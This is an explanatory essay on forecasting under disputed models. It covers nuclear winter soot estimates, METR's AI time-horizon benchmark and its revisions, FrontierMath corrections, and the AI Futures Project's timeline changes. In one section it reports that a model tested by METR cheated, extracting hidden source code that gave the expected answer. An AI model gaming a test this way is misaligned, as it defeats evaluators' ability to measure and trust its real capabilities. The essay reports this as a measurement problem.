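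|---|---|
| 5 | 255 million |
| 16 | 926 million |
| 47 | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 5.3 billion |

Each row has about three times as much soot as the one above, but the number of deaths rises by a factor of 3.6, then 2.7, then 2.1. At first the deaths rise faster than the soot. One reason is that a country with a food surplus can still feed its people after a small loss, but not after a larger one. Later the deaths rise more slowly than the soot, partly because the smoke is already blocking most of the light and partly because most of the world's population is already starving.

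Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food and that people get half of the grain now fed to livestock. Trade or better rationing could save many lives, while the breakdown of fuel and fertiliser supplies could cause more deaths. Xia and colleagues revised the crop part of the model and took the amount of soot as given, so their results are not evidence against Reisner and colleagues' soot estimates. *Extinction of the human species* sensibly gives Xia and colleagues' estimates of over 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion from one between Russia and the United States, then notes that Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder outcomes.

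The number of weapons also needs checking. Xia and colleagues' largest case has 4,400 warheads, more than twice the 2,000 in the largest of four scenarios that the National Academies proposed for future modelling. The Academies' committee thought a country was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

### What the National Academies concluded

The committee reviewed the evidence for each link but ran no models of its own. It judged scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust", but found that they understand much less about how countries would use the weapons, how the fires would behave, and how ecosystems and societies would respond (National Academies).

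The physics of sunlight and surface cooling is well established. If a lot of soot reaches the stratosphere, the surface will cool, and the land will cool faster than the sea. The committee was much less sure how much soot would get there. Researchers have better maps of the fuel in forests than of the fuel in cities, and nobody has measured how well rain removes soot from fires started by nuclear weapons. Moisture can also carry soot higher, since water vapour releases heat as it condenses and can lift a plume by several kilometres.

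Ross says the committee largely avoided judging which studies were more credible. The committee recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results. This would be especially useful for the fire models, because comparing climate models that all start with 5 million tonnes of soot would leave out the main dispute.

The newest research hasn't resolved it either. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths by damaging the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. It uses existing simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, some of them with improved chemistry. It is new evidence about ultraviolet light, but treating it as further confirmation that the soot would rise would count the same assumption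 twice. A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027.

### Tests by analogy

Since nobody can test the whole chain, researchers look for events that test one part of it. City fires are the closest match. In 1943 Allied incendiary bombs started a firestorm in Hamburg, a fire intense enough to draw in air from all sides and send it up in a single column. The National Academies cite an estimate that its smoke reached 9–12 km, high enough to enter the stratosphere on some days. Hiroshima also had a firestorm, but the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn. These cases show that bombing a city can start a firestorm but doesn't always do so. They are a poor guide to how often firestorms would happen today, because building materials and city layouts have changed.

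Satellite observations of Australia's 2019–20 wildfires provided a test of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies estimated that the fires produced 7.5 million tonnes of particles and that 1.1 million tonnes reached the stratosphere. They put the average share at 28%, with an uncertainty of 27 percentage points. Dividing the two central figures gives 15%. The average is higher because the amount of smoke at the surface is very uncertain, and the low values produce very large shares. Both figures are closer to the Los Alamos result of about a fifth than to the assumption that nearly all the soot rises. But many of the Australian fires were too weak to form storm clouds, so a figure for only the most intense week would probably be higher.

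The same smoke confirmed that sunlight can lift soot. Some of it rose from 14 to 30 km in about two months. However, most of the plume stayed below about 22 km, and simulations could match this only if black carbon, the part that absorbs sunlight most strongly, made up about 2.5% of the smoke. Some nuclear war studies had assumed pure black carbon, which rises faster and stays up longer. If smoke from cities is more like wildfire smoke, those studies overestimate how long it would stay up. But the other particles also block some light, and the Australian smoke destroyed ozone in ways that nuclear war studies had not included.

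Researchers can test the later links against volcanic eruptions. Large eruptions put sulphur particles into the stratosphere, and observations show that the surface then cools and rainfall declines. These observations are good evidence for the climate models' response to lost sunlight. They are weaker evidence for how long soot would last, because sulphur particles mostly reflect sunlight and so don't heat the air and rise as soot does. Eruptions provide no evidence of how high smoke from a city fire would rise.

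### The Kuwait prediction

Before Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait in early 1991, Sagan warned that smoke from such fires could reach the upper atmosphere and disrupt farming across South Asia. The wells burned until crews capped the last one in November. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the area around the Gulf by several degrees, but most of it stayed in the lower few kilometres of the atmosphere. Harvests in South Asia didn't fail, and Sagan later listed the warning among his own mistakes.

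The prediction failed on how high the smoke would rise, which is the step in the theory still in dispute. Defenders of nuclear winter point out that hundreds of separate oil well fires differ from a single fire several kilometres wide, and the plume simulations reviewed by the National Academies do show that larger and more intense fires send smoke higher. The difference is real, but Sagan had treated the wells as similar enough to base a prediction on them, so the failure should lower confidence in the theory somewhat.

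How much a similar event helps in choosing between two models depends on how good the analogy is. Suppose one view is that large fires readily send smoke into the stratosphere, and the other is that they rarely do. If the oil fires were a fair test, the chance of the smoke staying low is 10% on the first view and 90% on the second. If they weren't a fair test, the chance is 90% on both. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the test was fair gets a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.74, or 1.2, against the first view. At an 80% chance, the ratio is 3.5. She should choose that percentage before she looks at the result, and apply the same standard to the Australian smoke that did rise.

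### Reporting a forecast when models disagree

A report on the 100-bomb war should put the disputed link first and then give the results on each side of it.

| | Most smoke stays low | Most smoke rises |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | Reisner and colleagues | Robock, Mills and colleagues |
| Soot produced, million tonnes | About 4 | 5 |
| Soot high in the atmosphere, million tonnes | 0.8 | 5 |
| Peak global cooling | About 0.2°C | 1.1–1.4°C |
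| Deaths from famine | No comparable estimate | 255 million (Xia and colleagues) |

The 0.2°C comes from multiplying 0.8 by the National Academies' scale factor. The empty cell should stay empty, because Xia and colleagues didn't model so little soot and their results aren't proportional to the amount of soot.

Averaging the two columns would give a cooling of about 0.7°C, which neither model predicts. A commenter on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* objects to blending the models because they disagree about whether firestorms form at all. A real war could start firestorms in some cities and not in others, so an intermediate result is possible. But a forecaster who expects one needs to estimate how many cities would have firestorms, and averaging the models doesn't provide that estimate.

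Averaging the models can also lead to bad plans. Suppose a country would need no extra food under one model and 12 months' supply under the other. If its government stores the average, six months' supply, it wastes money if the first model is right and runs out of food halfway through if the second is right. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of how New Zealand could feed itself after a nuclear war, avoids this problem by giving separate results for several amounts of soot, including a case with no nuclear winter.

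Someone comparing nuclear winter with other dangers may still need a single number. She can give each model a probability and calculate the expected harm, as long as she publishes the probabilities and labels them as her own judgement. Counting papers is a poor way to choose the probabilities, because many of the papers that find severe cooling assume the same amount of soot, either 5 or 150 million tonnes. If a better fire model comes out, readers can change the probabilities and redo the calculation.

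## Correcting for a changed measuring instrument

Researchers who study nuclear winter have too few measurements. People who make forecasts about AI get new measurements every few months, but the tests keep changing, and a new test can shift a forecast even when AI systems are no more capable than before.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to become dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. The best system can now complete 5-hour tasks, and that length doubles every four months, so she expects the danger in a year. The testers then replace some of the test's tasks, and the same system scores 10 hours. If she keeps the 40-hour threshold, the system needs two more doublings instead of three, and her date moves four months earlier. But she based that threshold on the old test. If the new test doubles every system's score, she should raise the threshold to 80 hours and keep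 her original date.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of this kind, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times (2 hours for times of 1 and 4 hours). Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.

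METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. With the formula in a March 2026 post by METR (2026) slightly rearranged, the predicted success rate is

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 8 hours, the 80% horizon is 2 hours when β is 1, but only 30 minutes when β is 0.5.

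The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI system can work alone. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the method's main authors lists confusing the two as a common misreading and adds that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean even odds on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

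### Joining two versions of the test

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It removed 15 of the old tasks, changed 53 and added 73, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also switched to different testing software. The announcement gives readings on both versions for seven models:

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
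| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

The simplest way to join the two series is to use one model that METR measured on both. Claude Opus 4.5 measured 289 minutes on the old suite and 320 on the new one, so a checker could multiply every old reading by 1.11. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 122 minutes on the old suite would then become 135 on the new one.

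One model measured on both suites isn't enough, though. If the checker had used GPT-5, whose old reading is much closer to Sonnet 4.5's, she would have got 189 minutes. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, a ratio of 1.11 predicts 6 minutes, but the actual new reading is 3.5. Part of the problem is noise, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the new suite runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The ratio also depends on the model's ability, and is below 1 for both versions of GPT-4 and above 1 for the five stronger models.

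A better method uses all seven models. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the readings gives

new reading ≈ 0.35 × (old reading)^1.26

with both in minutes, which puts Sonnet 4.5 at about 150.

The exponent of 1.26 also explains why the trend got steeper. Each doubling on the old suite counts as 1.26 doublings on the new one, whereas a uniform 11% rise in the readings would have moved the whole line up without changing the doubling time. The old doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and dividing it by 1.26 gives 131 days. METR got the same figure when it refitted the trend, though the exact match is partly luck, because its two trends use somewhat different sets of models.

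| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the new suite, because METR kept its old readings for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of re-measuring them. If their readings had fallen as GPT-4's did, the long-run trend would have become faster too.

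METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023 is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR acknowledges that this offers limited reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but considers the new suite enough of an improvement to justify a slight change in what is measured.

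The new software affected the score less than the new tasks did. When METR ran the old tasks on the new software, Opus 4.5 scored 270 minutes instead of 289, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. With the new tasks as well, it scored 320. The overall ratio of 1.11 is therefore 0.93 for the software times 1.19 for the tasks.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) list the switch to the new suite as one reason they now expect automated coding earlier.

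### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its program had included a penalty for steepness, which made every curve a little too flat. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A curve that is too flat overstates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Suppose we know with confidence that a system succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks, but there are few longer tasks to test it on. With β at 1, its 50% horizon is 8 hours. With β at 0.8, the curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% at 11.3 hours. The error had less effect on the 50% horizons of models in the middle of the range, where there are plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point.

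This kind of revision is easier to handle than a new suite. METR had kept the results of every attempt, so it could recalculate the figures for old and new models in the same way, without a conversion ratio. But anyone who copied down the January figures shouldn't compare them with those METR calculated after the correction.

METR then checked how much other reasonable choices would change the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced this to about 7 hours. Allowing for errors in the human times could reduce it by 25–40%, since the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates. METR also altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's performance, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, because a few failures on easy tasks no longer flattened the fitted curve.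 The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

Most of these changes would lower the recent 50% horizons, but the new estimates generally stay within METR's published confidence intervals. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis, often a factor of 2 in each direction.

### Reaching the end of the scale

A test can't properly measure a system that passes nearly all of it. The new suite has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. METR (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February 2026. In May it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

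The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

Cheating made the next reading even less certain. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

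| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 131 days, that is about 20 months of progress. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

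The usual rule keeps the trend consistent, because changing the rule for one model would create a false jump. It may still underestimate GPT-5.6 Sol, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids assuming that it couldn't, but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

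METR released a further update in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

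Longer tasks extend the scale, but open-ended tasks change what it measures, so anyone joining these results to Time Horizon 1.1 should convert the two kinds of task separately. A model's combined score could fall because of the added judgement tasks, even if the model codes better than its predecessor.

### When the test has wrong answers

Errors in a test's questions can also distort a trend. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of all problems, and the hardest set, Tier 4, shrank from 50 to 43 problems.

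Faulty problems can lower the highest possible score on a test. If the answer key is wrong for 10 of 50 problems, a mathematician who solves every problem correctly scores 80%. When someone corrects the key, her score rises to 100% although her ability hasn't changed.

Todd compared FrontierMath scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026, but the benchmark was corrected between the two. In the worst case, the 42% of problems that were faulty had all been impossible to get right, so a score of 40% meant solving 69% of the sound problems. Even then, the rise from 69% to 94% would be real progress. The distortion is probably smaller, because some errors in a problem don't change which answer is marked correct. A checker could remove the distortion by re-marking the old answers with the corrected key and comparing only the problems in both versions.

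### Hours on the benchmark, minutes at work

A benchmark may be free of errors and still be a poor measure of ordinary work. The writer Ramez Naam makes this case against METR's trend in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI. He calculated an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

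Naam extrapolated the horizons of newer models from their scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, rather than measuring them directly. He counted about five points for each doubling of the 80% horizon, which gives roughly 9 hours for OpenAI. He also cites an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview from METR's own chart, which is 15 times the earlier OpenAI figure. The gap is large either way, but part of the factor of 33 depends on the trend having continued.

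The companies' own figures allow a rough check. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often its agents succeeded on research tasks of different lengths. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
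| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's figure for OpenAI therefore looks plausible, but "minutes, not hours" is true only at the 80% level. At 50%, OpenAI's agents had a horizon of about two hours, and METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about five times that. The real gap is probably larger, because by October OpenAI's researchers had newer models than GPT-5.6 Sol.

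Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The table only partly supports this. The 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's pace. The 80% figures are also fragile, since they extrapolate from tasks on which the agents mostly failed. If the October success rate on the shorter tasks had been 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes. Naam used monthly rates for a range of task lengths, a firmer basis than two points. He had only one period for Google, so there is no trend to check.

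OpenAI's success rates are an unstable measure. The company warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. If routine tasks go from 25% to 65% of the total, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. The success rate can also stay flat while agents improve, if researchers trust them with harder work.

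The mix of work matters a lot because success rates vary between kinds of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of assignments to write software for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

OpenAI's more ambitious claims don't contradict these rates. In September, OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed.

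### Why the two measures differ

Much of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to the task, while a company's researchers already know their own code. Naam notes an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as 2.5 hours for METR might then take an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes. This could explain the whole fivefold gap at the 50% level, but not the 33-fold gap at 80%.

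The tasks also differ from ordinary work, because METR chooses self-contained tasks that a computer can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks are unrealistic, including that they involve no other agents and that mistakes are rarely penalized. At work, goals change partway through a job, and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well. METR found that AI performance is substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

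Some real assignments are also ambiguous or impossible, or fail because a tool breaks. Such failures shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, and one assignment in six is impossible whatever its length. To succeed on 80% of all assignments, the system now has to succeed on 96% of the possible ones, which cuts its 80% horizon to 20 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls only to 5.3 hours. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for problems like these and says that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much, but the size of the allowance matters for the 80% horizon.

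A constant gap matters less for a forecast than a growing one. If workplace horizons were always 1/33 as long as benchmark horizons, they would be about five doublings behind, or 22 months at METR's rate since 2023. A forecaster could add that delay and otherwise keep her model. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, no fixed delay will correct the forecast, and she needs a separate growth rate for real work. To estimate that rate, she would need companies to publish success rates for the same kinds of task over time, using the same definition of success.

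## Revising AI timelines, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, keeps an unusually detailed record of its AI timelines, which are probability distributions over the date at which AI reaches a defined level of ability. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's founder, moved his median date for human-level AI later by about two and a half years, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his later by about three and a half. In April 2026, both moved their dates earlier. They did so again in August, and in November they moved them much earlier. They usually gave reasons, so readers can usually compare the size of a move with the evidence behind it.

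### The milestones and the record

News reports tend to give one date for "AGI", but the forecasters use several milestones:

- A superhuman coder could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. The April 2025 model forecast this.
- An automated coder is an AI system that a leading AI company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers. This milestone is slightly easier, and the project's newer model uses it.
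- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project means this when it gives a date for AGI.

The table gives the two forecasters' medians. The forecasts made up to January 2026 of when AI will be better than top experts come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that by April 2026 those dates had moved about 1.5 years earlier.

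| Forecast made | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland | Better than top experts, Kokotajlo | Better than top experts, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
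| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

These moves are small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by the end of 2020. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 the next year, after he underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the tests on which the forecasting tournament's participants also misjudged progress.

In April 2025, two versions of the project's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete.

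### A curve that reaches infinity

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that model. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady exponential growth and about 40% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

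The horizon in the model started at 15 minutes, and its first doubling took 4.5 months. With the faster curve, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n gets. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, and the formula gives meaningless answers for later dates, such as the complex number titotal got for 2030.

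Because the curve shoots up so fast, the inputs that ought to matter hardly do. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. This table uses a working year of 2,000 hours and leaves out the model's other adjustments:

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Months to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
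| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 45 |

An AI system that could barely do anything would be only eight months behind a real one. When a Reddit user entered 15 nanoseconds into the full model, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

The 10% therefore mattered more than almost anything else in the model, but the forecasters had given little evidence for it and hadn't let it vary between simulations. They also fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, despite METR's wide error bars.

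One of their arguments for faster growth, that companies now release models sooner after training them, actually supports slower growth. Suppose a company releases one model 7 months after finishing it, then releases a second model 24 months later, 1 month after finishing that one. It finished the two models 30 months apart, so anyone who goes by the release dates will overestimate the pace by 25%.

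Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He agreed to drop the argument about release dates and correct the write-up, but he disagreed with titotal about the general method. A revised model in June allowed the 10% to vary, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

The critique was about the reasoning, and a forecast based on bad reasoning can still be roughly right about the date. Fast progress in 2026 doesn't vindicate the curve, because many other curves also predicted it. The project later accepted part of titotal's view. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement over how much the horizon trend will speed up as one of the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

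### Later dates, then earlier ones

Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, citing the corrections to the model and METR's trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. He moved it to 2035 in November after seeing early results from the project's next model. Kokotajlo said that month that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

If the yearly risk is constant, the nine months that had passed since April 2025 would move the median nine months later. Kokotajlo's median moved about 29 months later, so at least a year and a half of the change must come from new evidence or a new model.

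In April 2026 both forecasters moved their forecasts for the automated coder at least a year earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons. They had switched to METR's new set of tasks and added three newly tested models. They had also shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. And Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

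A simple calculation can show how much each of the last two changes matters. Suppose the best system has an 80% horizon of one hour and growth is steadily exponential. A horizon of three working years is then 12.6 doublings away, or 69 months at 5.5 months each. A horizon of one working year is 11 doublings away, or 44 months at 4 months each. Of the 25 months saved, about 16 come from the faster doubling time and 9 from the lower requirement. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half, partly because growth can speed up in the project's model, which shortens both waits.

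METR's data support the faster doubling time, at least on METR's tasks. The lower requirement is the forecasters' judgement, and they conceded in August that an automated coder may not correspond to any finite horizon.

### The headlines of January 2026

When the project released its new model at the end of December 2025, several newspapers reported that the forecasters had moved their predicted date for the end of the world further into the future. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) relayed *The Guardian*'s report that the forecast for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and the forecast for superintelligence to 2034. A Japanese article, 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, put the delay at about four years.

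The AI Futures Project replied that such comparisons were wrong. The year 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year (the mode), while the new dates were medians or came from running the model with median parameters. Comparing Kokotajlo's old median for AGI with his new one gives a delay of about two and a half years. Some articles had also attributed the default dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, but those dates used Lifland's parameters.

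The project accepted some of the blame, since it hadn't reported its old medians or its new modes prominently. Its caution about 2027 was public, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's authors, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

Running a model with median parameters doesn't generally give the median date. Suppose AI has to pass through two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. If both stages take their median time, the total is four years. But the median total across the nine equally likely combinations is seven years, because one slow stage is enough to make the total long.

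The mode is also easy to misjudge when forecasters build a scenario step by step. On a forum page titled *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, an AI 2027 author said the scenario was faster than the authors' medians but close to most of their modes. A reader objected that always choosing the most likely next step gives too early a date. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking eight. Choosing the likelier duration for every step gives a total of 20 months, which has a probability of only 0.6%. The most likely total is 44 months, with four slow steps.

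### Three ways to anchor the model

The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. The forecasters have to estimate how much of it an automated coder would need. Until August 2026, they based this estimate on time horizons alone. In the August update, they added two methods, one based on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies) and the other on the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster assigned weights to all three methods.

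They prefer uplift because it's clearer what value would correspond to an automated coder. In the simplest version, (uplift − 1) doubles at a constant rate. The 1 is subtracted because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, and

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

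which gives May 2028. The result is sensitive to all three inputs:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

None of these alternatives is far-fetched. In one study, METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff found an uplift of 4. The full model's median requirement is 32.

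The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, with an adjustment for one unusually strong model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that AI was as useful to the company as having everyone work four times as fast. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. But exaggeration by staff would make the doubling time too short only if it were growing, because exaggerating the gain by a constant factor doesn't change the doubling time.

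The revenue method extrapolates from the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. This relationship could change for reasons unrelated to ability, such as prices. Growth in total industry revenue can also speed up when no company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3–4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises.

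Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he guessed the inputs to all three himself. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs.

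The forecasters also agree less than their medians suggest:

| Automated coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, though by less than in 2025.

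These forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The project's earlier documentation implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Part of the shift between April and August could therefore be a change of definition. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent an automated coder by November 2027, Kokotajlo's 50% becomes an unconditional 35%.

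### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared. It includes scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

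METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

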